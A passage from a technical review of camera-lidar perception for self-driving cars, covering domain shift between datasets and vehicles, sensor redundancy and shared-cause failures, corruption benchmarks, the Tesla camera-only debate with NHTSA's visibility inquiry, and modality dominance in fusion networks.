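Failures with combined causes are harder still to diagnose. Suppose a lidar can detect a pedestrian at 40 metres as long as at least 20% of the normal light returns. An old lidar with its diode at half power still detects the pedestrian in clear air, and so does a new lidar in fog with 300 metres' visibility, where 35% of the light returns. With the old diode in that fog, only 18% returns and the lidar misses the pedestrian. Neither a workshop test of the old diode in clear air nor a fog test of a new lidar would reveal this failure.

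## Working sensors in new places and on new vehicles

A clean, undamaged lidar on a clear day can still supply data that a detector handles badly. Cars in a new city may be longer, the light may differ from any in the training recordings, or the sensors may be mounted in different positions from those on the recording vehicle. Cleaning or replacing a sensor does not help, because its measurements are already correct. Detection suffers because patterns the network learned no longer hold, such as the length of a car, the number of lidar points on a pedestrian, or where in the image an object 20 metres away appears.

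### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

A lidar scanning a car from behind picks up only its rear and perhaps one side, so the detector has to estimate the car's length from the cars in its training data. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when the cars differ from those in training. They converted five driving datasets to a common format, trained a lidar-only detector called PointRCNN on each, and tested every version on all five.

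The average car box in KITTI, from Karlsruhe, is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 metres wide and 1.53 metres high. In the Waymo Open Dataset, from the United States, it is 4.80 metres long, 2.11 metres wide and 1.79 metres high. If a detector trained on KITTI gives an average Waymo car a box of the average KITTI size, that box can fill at most 53% of the true one. Wang and colleagues required an overlap of 70%, as KITTI does, so the box does not count as a correct detection.

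The same box would pass the nuScenes test. If its near end is in the right place, its centre is off by 46 centimetres, just within the strictest limit of half a metre. The error can still matter on the road, for instance when a vehicle overtakes a car that is nearly a metre longer than its box and pulls back in ahead of it.

The table gives results for unobstructed Waymo cars within 30 metres. The middle column compares the boxes as seen from above, ignoring height.

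| Detector tested on Waymo | AP from above | AP in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Same, with the average size difference added to its boxes | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Same, retrained on resized KITTI cars | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Same, retrained on ten labelled Waymo frames | 87.4 | 70.9 |
| Same, with each car's true size substituted | not given | 77.1 |
| Trained on Waymo | 90.1 | 85.3 |

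(The paper's text describes the 45.2 as a result for moderately difficult cars, but its results table lists it under the easy ones.)

Giving the predicted boxes their true sizes, with position and heading unchanged, closed 89% of the gap in 3D. This overstates the effect of national differences in car size, because it also removes size errors that a locally trained detector would make. On Argoverse, another American dataset, the KITTI detector scored 65.7 with true sizes, while a detector trained on Argoverse scored 57.8. But a separate test also suggests that the detectors found the cars and drew the boxes inaccurately. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes to 40% on KITTI, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained there.

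A developer entering a new country can look up the average car size there. The researchers therefore enlarged the labelled KITTI cars, along with the lidar points inside them, by the difference between KITTI's average and the new country's, then continued training the detector on the altered data. This closed 56% of the gap. Averages from car sales data worked slightly less well. Adding the difference to the predicted boxes instead corrected their outlines from above but barely raised the 3D score, so most of the remaining error must have been vertical.

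Some of the size difference comes from labelling. Waymo puts lorries and buses in the same class as cars, which raises its average size. Sales data suggest that American cars are 14 centimetres wider than German ones, but the boxes in the other four datasets are 37 centimetres wider than KITTI's. The correction helped less between American datasets and sometimes lowered the score.

### Lidar beams and mounting height

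KITTI's lidar spreads 64 beams over 28 degrees. At 40 metres, neighbouring beams are 0.3 metres apart, so five or six hit an adult, compared with about two from the nuScenes lidar. A detector trained to recognise pedestrians from five or six rows of points may not recognise them from two rows.

Extra points can also cause trouble. Waymo cars have about ten times as many points as nuScenes cars. Wang and colleagues trained a second lidar-only detector, PIXOR, on Waymo and tested it on nearby KITTI cars. Its bird's-eye-view AP was 9.8, compared with 87.2 after training on KITTI. PointRCNN, also trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, reached 51.9. PointRCNN resamples every scene to a fixed number of points, and PIXOR transferred better from Waymo when Wang and colleagues added this step.

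Mounting height changes which surfaces the lidar can scan. At 1.8 metres above the road, its beams reach the roof of a car 1.5 metres tall. At 1.3 metres they cannot reach the roof, and the car hides more of what is behind it. A beam angled 5 degrees downwards meets the road 15 metres away instead of 21. If the software measures height from the sensor, every object also appears half a metre higher than in training data collected at 1.8 metres.

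In most comparisons between datasets, the country and the labelling rules differ as well as the lidar. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) keeps those two fixed by using data from two vehicles, recorded in the same region of Japan and labelled by the same rules. The RoboTaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and smaller ones around it, while the RoboBus has lidars at the front, rear and front corners.

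On RoboBus data, a detector trained on RoboTaxi data scored 53.1 mAP, while one trained on RoboBus data scored 62.0. The RoboTaxi detector scored lowest on buses, with an AP of 36.4, but its 65.0 on pedestrians was about the same as the RoboBus detector's. The sensor layout may not explain the whole difference. Adding RoboBus recordings to the training data raised the AP for buses on the RoboTaxi's own test from 49.7 to 66.4, so the RoboTaxi recordings may have contained too few buses.

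### Camera position and lens

To estimate distance from an image, a detector like BEVFusion can use how far below the horizon an object meets the road. On a flat road, this offset is proportional to the camera's height divided by the object's distance. If the training camera was 1.6 metres high and the new one is 1.1, a car 20 metres away meets the road at the same offset below the horizon as a car 29 metres away did in training. A network that relied only on this cue would place the car's features 9 metres too far away.

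Apparent size is another cue to distance, and it depends on the lens. With 1.5 times the focal length, a car at 30 metres looks as large as one at 20 metres did with the original lens. If the network estimates depth from the image alone, exact sensor alignment does not prevent either error, because the network's weights store the relation between image and distance.

In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), Embacher, Holtz and colleagues used a driving simulator to isolate the effect of camera position. They recorded the same traffic from the camera positions of an SUV and of a subcompact car, whose cameras sat closer together and half a metre lower. The lenses and the number of cameras stayed the same. The table gives mAP on the subcompact's images for six camera-only detectors.

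| Detector | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Trained on SUV images redrawn from the subcompact's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer, single frames | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |

BEVFormer starts from the squares of the BEV map and uses the known camera position to find where each one appears in the images, so it does not have to estimate depth first. BEVDet, like BEVFusion, estimates depth first to place image features on the map, and it lost more performance than BEVFormer. PETR and StreamPETR lost the most. They add position codes to the image features and update their queries over several rounds, and Embacher and colleagues think these updates become fitted to one camera layout. The experiment did not include a detector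 that combines position codes with lidar data, as the Cross Modal Transformer does.

The last column shows the results of training on SUV scenes rendered as the subcompact's cameras would have seen them. A second network reconstructed each scene in 3D to produce these images. Training on them recovered more than half of the average performance loss but barely helped BEVDet.

*CoIn3D* (2026) supports the finding with a test on real nuScenes images redrawn in Waymo's camera layout. Direct transfer gave 12.6 mAP, compared with 43.6 for the reference detector, and a method that corrects for the layout reached 40.1. The scenes were the same throughout, so a change of city cannot explain the loss.

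### Fusion in a new place

Adding a camera to a lidar detector can reduce the drop in accuracy in a new city, but in the one direct comparison, most of the drop remained. *DeepFusion* (2022) trained lidar-only and lidar-camera detectors on the three cities of the Waymo Open Dataset, then tested them on pedestrians in Kirkland, near Seattle. It scored them by average precision (AP), weighted by how accurately they predicted each pedestrian's heading.

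| | Training cities | Kirkland | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 63.0 | 27.6 | 44% |
| Lidar and camera | 67.0 | 34.6 | 52% |

The camera added 4.0 points in the familiar cities and 7.0 in Kirkland. (The paper gives the Kirkland gain as 8.0, which does not match its scores.) Kirkland may also be harder for any detector. The test did not include a detector trained there, and it did not separate the effect of the place from that of the weather.

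In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) took BEVFusion, trained on nuScenes, and tested it on their own vehicle without retraining. Its score fell from 69.2 mAP on nuScenes to 32.9 by day and 24.1 in the evening. The vehicle had a 32-beam roof lidar, as in nuScenes, but only one camera instead of six, and the test used just 200 frames. The result shows that a fusion detector can lose more than half its score on a new vehicle, but not whether fusion made the loss larger or smaller, because they didn't test a lidar-only detector.

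Fusion can also carry a change in one sensor's data into the combined map. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, use this in training a camera-radar detector. They alter an image's contrast and texture, leave the radar data unchanged, and compute the fused map f from the original image and f̂ from the altered one. The sensitivity is

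ρ = 1 − cos(f, f̂)

which is 0 if the two maps point in the same direction as lists of numbers. During training they then shift the fused map in directions typical of such changes, with larger shifts where ρ is higher, so that the output layers learn to tolerate them. They report that this improved three camera-radar detectors when tested on a dataset other than the one used for training. The method needs no data from the new place, but it only imitates changes in the images, so it would not teach the detector about longer cars.

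### Training on more varied data

If a detector fails because its training data came from one city and one vehicle, training it on data from many cities and vehicles may help, and some results support this. Wang and colleagues found that the detector trained on KITTI, which was recorded on clear days around one city, usually transferred worst. Tanaka and colleagues found that training on data from both the RoboTaxi and the RoboBus raised mAP from 58.6 to 63.3 on the RoboTaxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 on the RoboBus. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that joint training on five datasets consistently improved detection over training on one.

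In other studies, pooling datasets did not reliably improve detection. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports that mixing datasets improved the detection of pedestrians in 2D images by up to 4% but lowered 3D detection by nearly 20% in some settings. *CoIn3D* found that simply combining nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft did not improve camera-only detection, because the camera layouts differed too much. In *Self-Supervised Pre-training with Combined Datasets for 3D Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a plain mixture of three datasets sometimes gave worse results than nuScenes alone, but the mixture helped once the network also received learned inputs specific to each dataset.

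Conflicting labels may explain part of the disagreement. Argoverse labels the Ford F-Series pickup as a car, while nuScenes labels some of these pickups as trucks, so a detector trained on both gets contradictory labels for the same shape. The two vehicles in Japan, by contrast, shared one set of labelling rules. *UniFlow* (2025) pooled lidar datasets to train a model that estimates how each point moves, a task that needs no class labels. The pooled model beat models trained on single datasets by 30.1% and 22.5% on two datasets whose sensors were not in its training data.

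Cameras add another conflict because the same image can correspond to different distances through different lenses. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that an existing camera-only detector failed when trained on mixed focal lengths. A detector that accounts for the lens improved on KITTI from 24.4 AP when trained on one dataset to 26.5 with two and 28.9 with three.

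More varied data therefore seems to help if the labels agree and the network can account for the sensor layout, but it doesn't remove the problem. Most of these tests used new recordings from datasets already in the training mix, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector would work in a new city or on a new vehicle. *UniFlow* did test on unseen sensors, but it estimated motion rather than detecting objects.

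### Adapting during use

A detector can also go on learning after it arrives in a new place. No one has labelled the data there, so the detector's own output has to serve as the labels. The usual method, self-training, repeats these steps:

1. The current detector processes new recordings.
2. Software keeps the boxes above a confidence limit and treats them as correct. Engineers call them pseudo-labels.
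3. Training adjusts the network so that its output comes closer to the pseudo-labels.
4. The updated detector processes the next recordings.

If most of the pseudo-labels are right, the network learns what local objects look like to its own sensors. But if a detector trained in Germany draws boxes that are too short for American cars, its pseudo-labels will have the same error. More recordings do not average this error out, because it goes in the same direction for most cars. And if a pedestrian's score falls below the threshold, training treats that spot as empty road, which teaches the network to give similar pedestrians even lower scores.

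Tanaka and colleagues tried self-training on the RoboBus with pseudo-labels from a larger detector. The RoboTaxi detector's mAP fell from 53.1 to 52.0. Its score for buses rose from 36.4 to 40.5, but its scores fell from 46.9 to 42.6 for bicycles and from 65.0 to 58.6 for pedestrians, probably because the pseudo-labels were poor for small objects. They trained offline, whereas a vehicle that adapts while driving may have only its own detector to learn from. Without true labels, it also cannot measure whether its accuracy is falling.

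A more limited adaptation changes only how features are scaled. A network can replace the averages stored during training with averages from recent frames, which may help if the whole city is darker than the training data. After a long tunnel, though, the recent averages come from inside the tunnel, and the detector needs time to readjust. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by training a small correction network in advance and keeping its weights fixed while driving. It computes a new scaling for each frame and also repairs damaged parts of the fused map. On their test vehicle, it raised BEVFusion's mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 in the evening, still far below the score on nuScenes.

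A small amount of human labelling worked much better than pseudo-labels on the RoboBus. Retraining the RoboTaxi detector on 10% of the labelled RoboBus data raised its mAP from 53.1 to 61.8, almost level with the detector trained on all of that data from the start.

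## When a second sensor helps, and when both fail together

Developers fit a second sensor partly as a backup, so that a lidar can find a pedestrian the camera misses in the dark. The backup should make missed objects extremely rare if each sensor misses few objects by itself, the misses are independent, and the rule for combining the sensors keeps the answer of whichever one is right. Independence means that the lidar is no more likely to miss an object the camera missed than any other object.

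If two sensors each miss 1% of objects and their misses are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of objects. Out of a million pedestrians, each sensor misses 10,000, but both miss only 100.

A 1% chance that both sensors miss an object is optimistic for a single frame, because a lidar alone probably misses many distant objects, which return few points or none. The benefit comes from multiplying two small miss rates, so it shrinks quickly as those rates rise. If each sensor misses 20% of objects, both miss the same object 4% of the time, even if their misses are independent.

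### Misses with a shared cause

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a bank of dense fog. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Out of the million pedestrians, both sensors miss 1,000 for the shared reason. Each misses another 9,000 for reasons of its own, and by chance 81 of those are the same people. In total 1,081 pedestrians escape both sensors, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the figure for independent misses. With p for the miss rate of each sensor and β for the shared fraction, the formula is

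P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term sets a minimum for the number of missed pedestrians. A third sensor that the same fog disables would find nearly all of the 81 pedestrians but none of the 1,000. Improving how well the sensors work in clear weather wouldn't find any of the 1,000 either.

Both sensors can also miss the same object without any single event disabling them both. Suppose 5% of driving takes place in fog, where each sensor misses 10.5% of objects, and each misses 0.5% the rest of the time, so each misses 1% overall. Even if the misses are independent within fog and within clear weather, both sensors miss 0.0575% of all objects, nearly six times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent overall. About 96% of these double misses happen in fog, where both sensors miss 1.1% of objects. Distance has a similar effect, because distant objects are harder for both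 sensors to detect.

Sensors can also fail together for reasons other than weather. Two sensors may use the same power supply, clock or roof rack. Their detectors may have been trained on the same labelled recordings, so neither has been trained on a vehicle that the recordings lack. Several cameras on one car cover different directions and can compensate for each other if a lens cracks, but darkness and fog degrade all of them at once.

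There is little research on such combinations. According to Possenti and colleagues, one testing framework, FADE, injects camera and lidar faults that stem from the same environmental condition. Another group diagnoses camera and lidar faults by comparing those sensors with a radar that it assumes is always sound, which excludes any cause that affects all three. The value of one tenth used for β above is also an assumption. A developer who validates the sensors separately and multiplies their miss rates assumes that β is zero.

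### Reporting what either sensor sees, or only what both see

The third premise depends on whether the software's rule is to report an object when either sensor detects it or only when both do. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of objects and raises a false alarm in 1% of frames. In the "shared" columns, a tenth of each sensor's errors have a common cause. The last row adds a third sensor with the same error rates, and the software reports any object that at least two of the three detect.

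| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

The argument for redundancy assumes the "either" rule. Adding a second sensor nearly doubles the misses under the "both" rule and nearly doubles the false alarms under the "either" rule. At ten frames a second, a car with one sensor would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a car using the "either" rule would get one every five. Under the "both" rule, false alarms would come about 17 minutes apart if they were independent, but only a minute and a half apart with the shared causes. Spray can cause false alarms in a camera and a lidar at the same time, while a radar's ghost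 car behind a barrier does not appear in the camera image.

Driving software usually waits until an object has appeared in several frames before braking. This removes brief false alarms but delays the response to real objects, and it does little about lasting errors, such as those caused by a drop on the lens.

False alarms matter because a car may brake for them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in 2022 into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas and closed it in July 2026, saying the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

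Late fusion can apply either rule explicitly, or it can combine the two sensors' confidence scores, which works well only if the scores match the actual probability of being correct. A mid-fusion detector such as BEVFusion instead learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor's features, and these weights may not favour the more reliable sensor when one of them degrades.

### Dong and colleagues' 27 corruptions

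Dong, Kang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, compared single-sensor and fusion detectors on damaged data in 2023. (They are a different group from the Dong and colleagues who tried BEVFusion on their own vehicle.) They designed 27 corruptions, each at five severities:

- Four kinds of weather affect both sensors: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.
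- Ten are sensor faults. Seven damage the lidar data, for example by thinning the points, narrowing the field of view or adding random errors to the points' positions, and three add noise to the images.
- Three come from motion: errors in correcting the point cloud for the vehicle's own movement, fast-moving objects, and image blur.
- Eight alter the objects. Five remove or disturb lidar points on them, and three stretch, skew or rotate them in both sensors' data.
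- Two break the match between the sensors, by shifting their assumed positions or by holding one sensor's data back a frame.

They applied these to the validation recordings of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI lacks the information for three of the corruptions, so KITTI-C has 24. The researchers tested 11 detectors on KITTI-C, ten on nuScenes-C and three on Waymo-C. These 24 detectors represent 19 designs, since some designs appear on more than one dataset. The overall score averages AP over the severities s of each corruption c, and then over the set C of corruptions:

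AP_cor = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s AP_c,s

The relative loss is (AP_clean − AP_cor)/AP_clean.

The next table gives AP on KITTI-C for cars of moderate difficulty. PV-RCNN and PointPillars use only lidar, while EPNet and Focals Conv attach image features to the lidar data. The Gaussian noise is random error drawn from a bell curve.

| Condition | PV-RCNN | PointPillars | EPNet | Focals Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
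| Clean | 84.39 | 78.41 | 82.72 | 85.88 |
| Snow | 52.35 | 36.47 | 34.58 | 34.77 |
| Fog | 79.47 | 64.28 | 44.35 | 44.55 |
| Fast-moving objects | 54.60 | 50.15 | 55.78 | 49.14 |
| Gaussian noise in lidar | 65.11 | 74.68 | 60.88 | 82.14 |
| Gaussian noise in camera | – | – | 80.64 | 80.97 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | – | 35.14 | 43.01 |

On clean data, Focals Conv is slightly ahead of PV-RCNN. In snow, which degrades the data from both sensors, it falls 17.6 points behind. When only the lidar data are noisy, it leads by 17 points. Dong and colleagues explain that accurate images can make up for noisy lidar points, but when the images are corrupted too, errors in both inputs reduce a fusion detector's accuracy. To check this, they added noise to the camera and lidar data at the same time. Focals Conv then became less accurate than lidar-only detectors, which camera noise cannot affect.

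The other detectors fit this explanation less well. EPNet also has clean images to use when the lidar is noisy, yet it scores 60.88, lower than PV-RCNN. PointPillars has no camera and loses only 5% of its clean score, about the same as Focals Conv. A detector's internal design therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it has a camera. EPNet also has the highest score of all 11 detectors on fast-moving objects, 55.78, although Dong and colleagues say lidar-only detectors do better in that condition. Fog supports their account most clearly, as both fusion detectors score below all six lidar-only ones.

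### Snow in nuScenes-C

On nuScenes-C, snow favours fusion. The table gives mAP. BEVFormer uses only cameras and CenterPoint only lidar, and the other three combine the two.

| Condition | BEVFormer | CenterPoint | FUTR3D | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.65 | 59.28 | 64.17 | 66.38 | 68.45 |
| Snow | 5.73 | 55.90 | 52.73 | 63.30 | 62.84 |
| Fog | 32.76 | 43.78 | 53.19 | 53.67 | 54.10 |
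| Strong sunlight | 41.68 | 54.20 | 57.70 | 55.14 | 64.42 |
| Gaussian noise in lidar | – | 45.79 | 58.94 | 55.10 | 60.64 |
| Gaussian noise in camera | 15.04 | – | 54.96 | 64.52 | 64.44 |
| Motion-correction errors | – | 11.02 | 31.87 | 9.01 | 27.57 |
| One sensor a frame late | – | – | 51.43 | 43.65 | 49.02 |
| Average of all corruptions tested | 22.79 | 49.81 | 56.99 | 58.73 | 61.03 |

TransFusion and BEVFusion stay about seven points ahead of the lidar-only CenterPoint in snow, while FUTR3D drops behind it. Part of the lead comes from their higher scores on clean data. BEVFusion loses 8% of its clean score in snow and CenterPoint loses 6%, so adding a camera improves accuracy in snow but doesn't reduce the proportion lost.

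Dong and colleagues think that most detectors withstand the weather corruptions on nuScenes-C because the nuScenes training data include bad weather, such as rain, while KITTI has none. In snow, the lidar-only detector PointPillars lost 53% of its score on KITTI-C but less than 1% on nuScenes-C, which supports the idea that the dataset, rather than fusion, accounts for much of the difference. KITTI's stricter scoring may also contribute.

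The three fusion detectors also tolerate different kinds of damage to their input. Image noise lowers FUTR3D's score by 12.9% on average, compared with 2.5% for TransFusion and 5.3% for BEVFusion. When errors in motion correction badly distort the point cloud, FUTR3D scores 31.87 and TransFusion scores 9.01. Dong and colleagues attribute these differences to how much each detector relies on each sensor, with one sensor dominating in extreme cases. They also tried altering the training data in several ways to make detectors more robust, but this hardly helped.

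Later work has found and reduced the same weakness in a related task, labelling every lidar point with its class and the object it belongs to. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) summarises experiments showing that fusing a corrupted sensor could give worse results than using one sound sensor, with leading methods losing 5 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. Mohan's own method estimates how unreliable the image features are and reduces their weight to match. When a sensor failed, his method lost 1.2 points, while an existing fusion method lost about 5. Mohan reported these figures for his own method, but they suggest that training can satisfy the third premise of redundancy.

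### What the averages can settle

Dong and colleagues caution that the averages in the last row of the nuScenes-C table are not directly comparable, because each type of detector was tested on a different set of corruptions. Fusion ranks first and cameras last, but CenterPoint's average covers 21 corruptions and leaves out camera noise, while BEVFusion's covers all 27.

Comparing the two types only on corruptions that both were tested on removes this problem. On nuScenes-C, the published scores average 60.5 for BEVFusion and 49.8 for CenterPoint across the 21 shared corruptions. On KITTI-C, they average 71.3 for Focals Conv and 72.6 for PV-RCNN across the 19 shared corruptions. Fusion is well ahead on nuScenes-C but slightly behind on KITTI-C, so the paper's general finding that fusion detectors are more robust depends largely on nuScenes-C.

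Even the restricted averages give every corruption equal weight, so the five of the 19 that disturb lidar points on single objects together count five times as much as snow. The weights would need to vary by location, with snow counting more for a car in northern Sweden than for one in Singapore.

The averages are even less informative about camera-only detectors. Dong and colleagues simulated snow with a physical model for the lidar and with image effects for the camera, so the same severity number may not represent the same snowfall for both. This makes it hard to interpret BEVFormer's score of 5.73 in snow, which looks like a near-total failure. Simulated sunlight leaves BEVFormer's score unchanged, although a low sun can blind a real camera.

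The benchmarks show that camera-lidar fusion can help or hurt detection, depending on the damage and the detector. They can't establish whether a car needs sensors other than cameras, because the detectors tested are research models trained on public datasets, and none uses radar.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver assistance system that a person must supervise, now uses only cameras. Companies such as Waymo combine cameras, lidar and radar.

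Tesla argues that conflicting sensors make a car less safe. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). In the same post, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should suffice.

A poor second sensor can do harm. Suppose a camera system misses 0.1% of objects and raises false alarms in 0.1% of frames, while a cheap radar misses 20% and raises false alarms in 2%. If the car acts when either sensor detects an object, misses fall to 0.02%, but false alarms rise to 2.1%, 21 times as many as with the camera alone. If it acts only when both detect an object, it misses just over 20% of objects. To avoid this tradeoff, engineers must build software that decides which sensor to rely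 on, and that decision is hardest in unusual conditions, for which there is little training data.

More sensors also bring new ways to fail. A mismatch between lidar and camera, which cannot occur in a car without lidar, halved the score of Focals Conv on KITTI-C. On nuScenes-C, delaying one sensor by a frame reduced BEVFusion's score to 49.02, ten points below CenterPoint's score with a working lidar and no camera.

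### The case for several sensors

Developers who use several sensors can reply that the harm comes from the weighting. Suppose a camera estimates the sideways position of a car ahead with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and a radar with one of 1 metre. If the errors are independent and have no consistent bias, a weighted average that gives the camera a share w has the variance

w² × 0.5² + (1 − w)² × 1²

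With equal weights, the typical error is 0.56 metres, so adding the radar makes the estimate worse than using the camera alone. The best setting here puts 80% of the weight on the camera and gives an error of 0.45 metres, which is better than either sensor alone. A second sensor with independent errors always improves the estimate if the weights are right.

The right weights change with conditions. If fog triples the camera's error to 1.5 metres and the software still gives the camera 80% of the weight, the combined error is 1.22 metres, worse than the radar alone. With corrected weights, it is 0.83 metres. Both sides can therefore be right about different systems, depending on whether the software can estimate, while driving, how far to trust each sensor. Mohan's results are some evidence that it can.

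A second reply is that removing a sensor only hides the conflict. If a camera misses a car in the fog and the radar detects it, the software can at least tell from the disagreement that something is wrong and slow down. A car with only cameras has no other kind of sensor to check them against. Human drivers show that vision can be enough for ordinary driving, but they also crash in fog and glare.

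This case is stronger for radar than for lidar. Simulated fog lowered the score of the lidar-only CenterPoint by 26%, compared with 21% for the camera-based BEVFormer, although Jalopnik claims that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. Lidar has a clearer advantage in glare or darkness.

The disagreement may have been largely about the quality of the radar available in 2021, which would make it narrower than the public statements suggest. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays earlier reporting, says Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would work better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar existed. This account is third-hand.

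### The US inquiry into FSD in poor visibility

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why the agency upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is best at measuring the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead, but the document does not establish that it would have prevented any of the crashes.

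In June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the regulator, Tesla began work on an update to its software for detecting poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. The company has also said that a newer technique, which processes the camera's direct photon counts, eliminates the effect of glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars. NHTSA also believes that crashes may be under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

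In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for all materials related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. It also asked what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes altered the number of real hazards that the system missed. This second request concerns the trade-off between the "either" and "both" rules, in a form that arises even with a single kind of sensor.

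Tesla had until 12 August to answer. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

The inquiry may not resolve the dispute over sensors. NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver, which Tesla might be able to correct with better software and earlier alerts. Investigators also can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes without knowing the distance driven in such conditions, and the nine crashes provide no comparison with similar cars that have radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but has not asked it to separate miles driven in fog or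 glare from those driven in clear weather.

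## Fusion networks that depend on one sensor

A fusion detector can miss a pedestrian whom one of its sensors records clearly. If the lidar stops working on a bright afternoon, the camera images still show the people on the road, and a camera-only detector would find many of them. Most camera-lidar detectors in published tests find no one when the lidar fails, because training has made them so reliant on lidar that they cannot use the images alone. This excessive reliance on one sensor is called modality dominance.

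Better sensors do not fix a fusion network's dependence on one sensor, because the network already receives the data it needs. To test for this dependence, researchers remove one sensor's data and compare the fusion detector with a detector trained on the other sensor alone. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues (2022) proposed that the fusion detector should, at a minimum, perform no worse than the single-sensor detector.

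### Why joint training favours lidar

The camera and lidar branches of a fusion network learn from the same error, so once one branch has removed most of it, the other has little left to learn from. Suppose a simplified network gives each candidate object a lidar score s_L and a camera score s_C, and converts their sum into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(s_L + s_C))

For a real pedestrian, the training signal to each branch is 1 − p, the gap between the network's answer and the right one. Both scores start at 0, so p is 0.5 and the signal is 0.5. Lidar measures position directly, so its score might climb to 3 while the camera's has only reached 0.2. Then p is 0.96, and the camera branch receives a signal of 0.04. Training alone, it would have received 0.45 at the same point. If the lidar later fails, the camera's 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55, little better than a guess. (The scores are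 invented.)

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that a similar process occurs in a simple classifier with two modalities. It has one layer per modality, adds up the resulting features and picks the class with the highest total. The total for class j is

f_j(X) = Σ_l [σ(w_j,l,1 · X¹) + σ(w_j,l,2 · X²)]

where X¹ and X² are the data of the two modalities and each w is a learned pattern that the network compares with them. The function σ ignores negative matches and shrinks weak ones. Near zero it grows as x^q, with q at least 3, so its slope grows as x^(q−1). With q = 3, a modality whose random starting pattern happens to match a class twice as well gets four times the training signal. It pulls ahead, removes most of the error and leaves the other modality largely untrained.

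Huang and colleagues use the term "modality competition" for cases where a jointly trained network learns to use only one of its two modalities. This raises the error rate because that modality is sometimes too weak to identify the class by itself. They also trained networks to classify items from images and text. The best single-modality network outperformed the joint one, and the image features from joint training were useless for some classes.

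In their theory, random starting weights determine which modality the network comes to rely on, so the theory does not explain why that modality is nearly always lidar rather than the camera. In *SiMO*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed that lidar models converge faster. They hypothesize that this is because a network can read 3D positions almost directly from a point cloud but has to infer them from an image, and that the lidar branch comes to dominate joint training because it learns faster.

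### Empty and damaged features in a shared map

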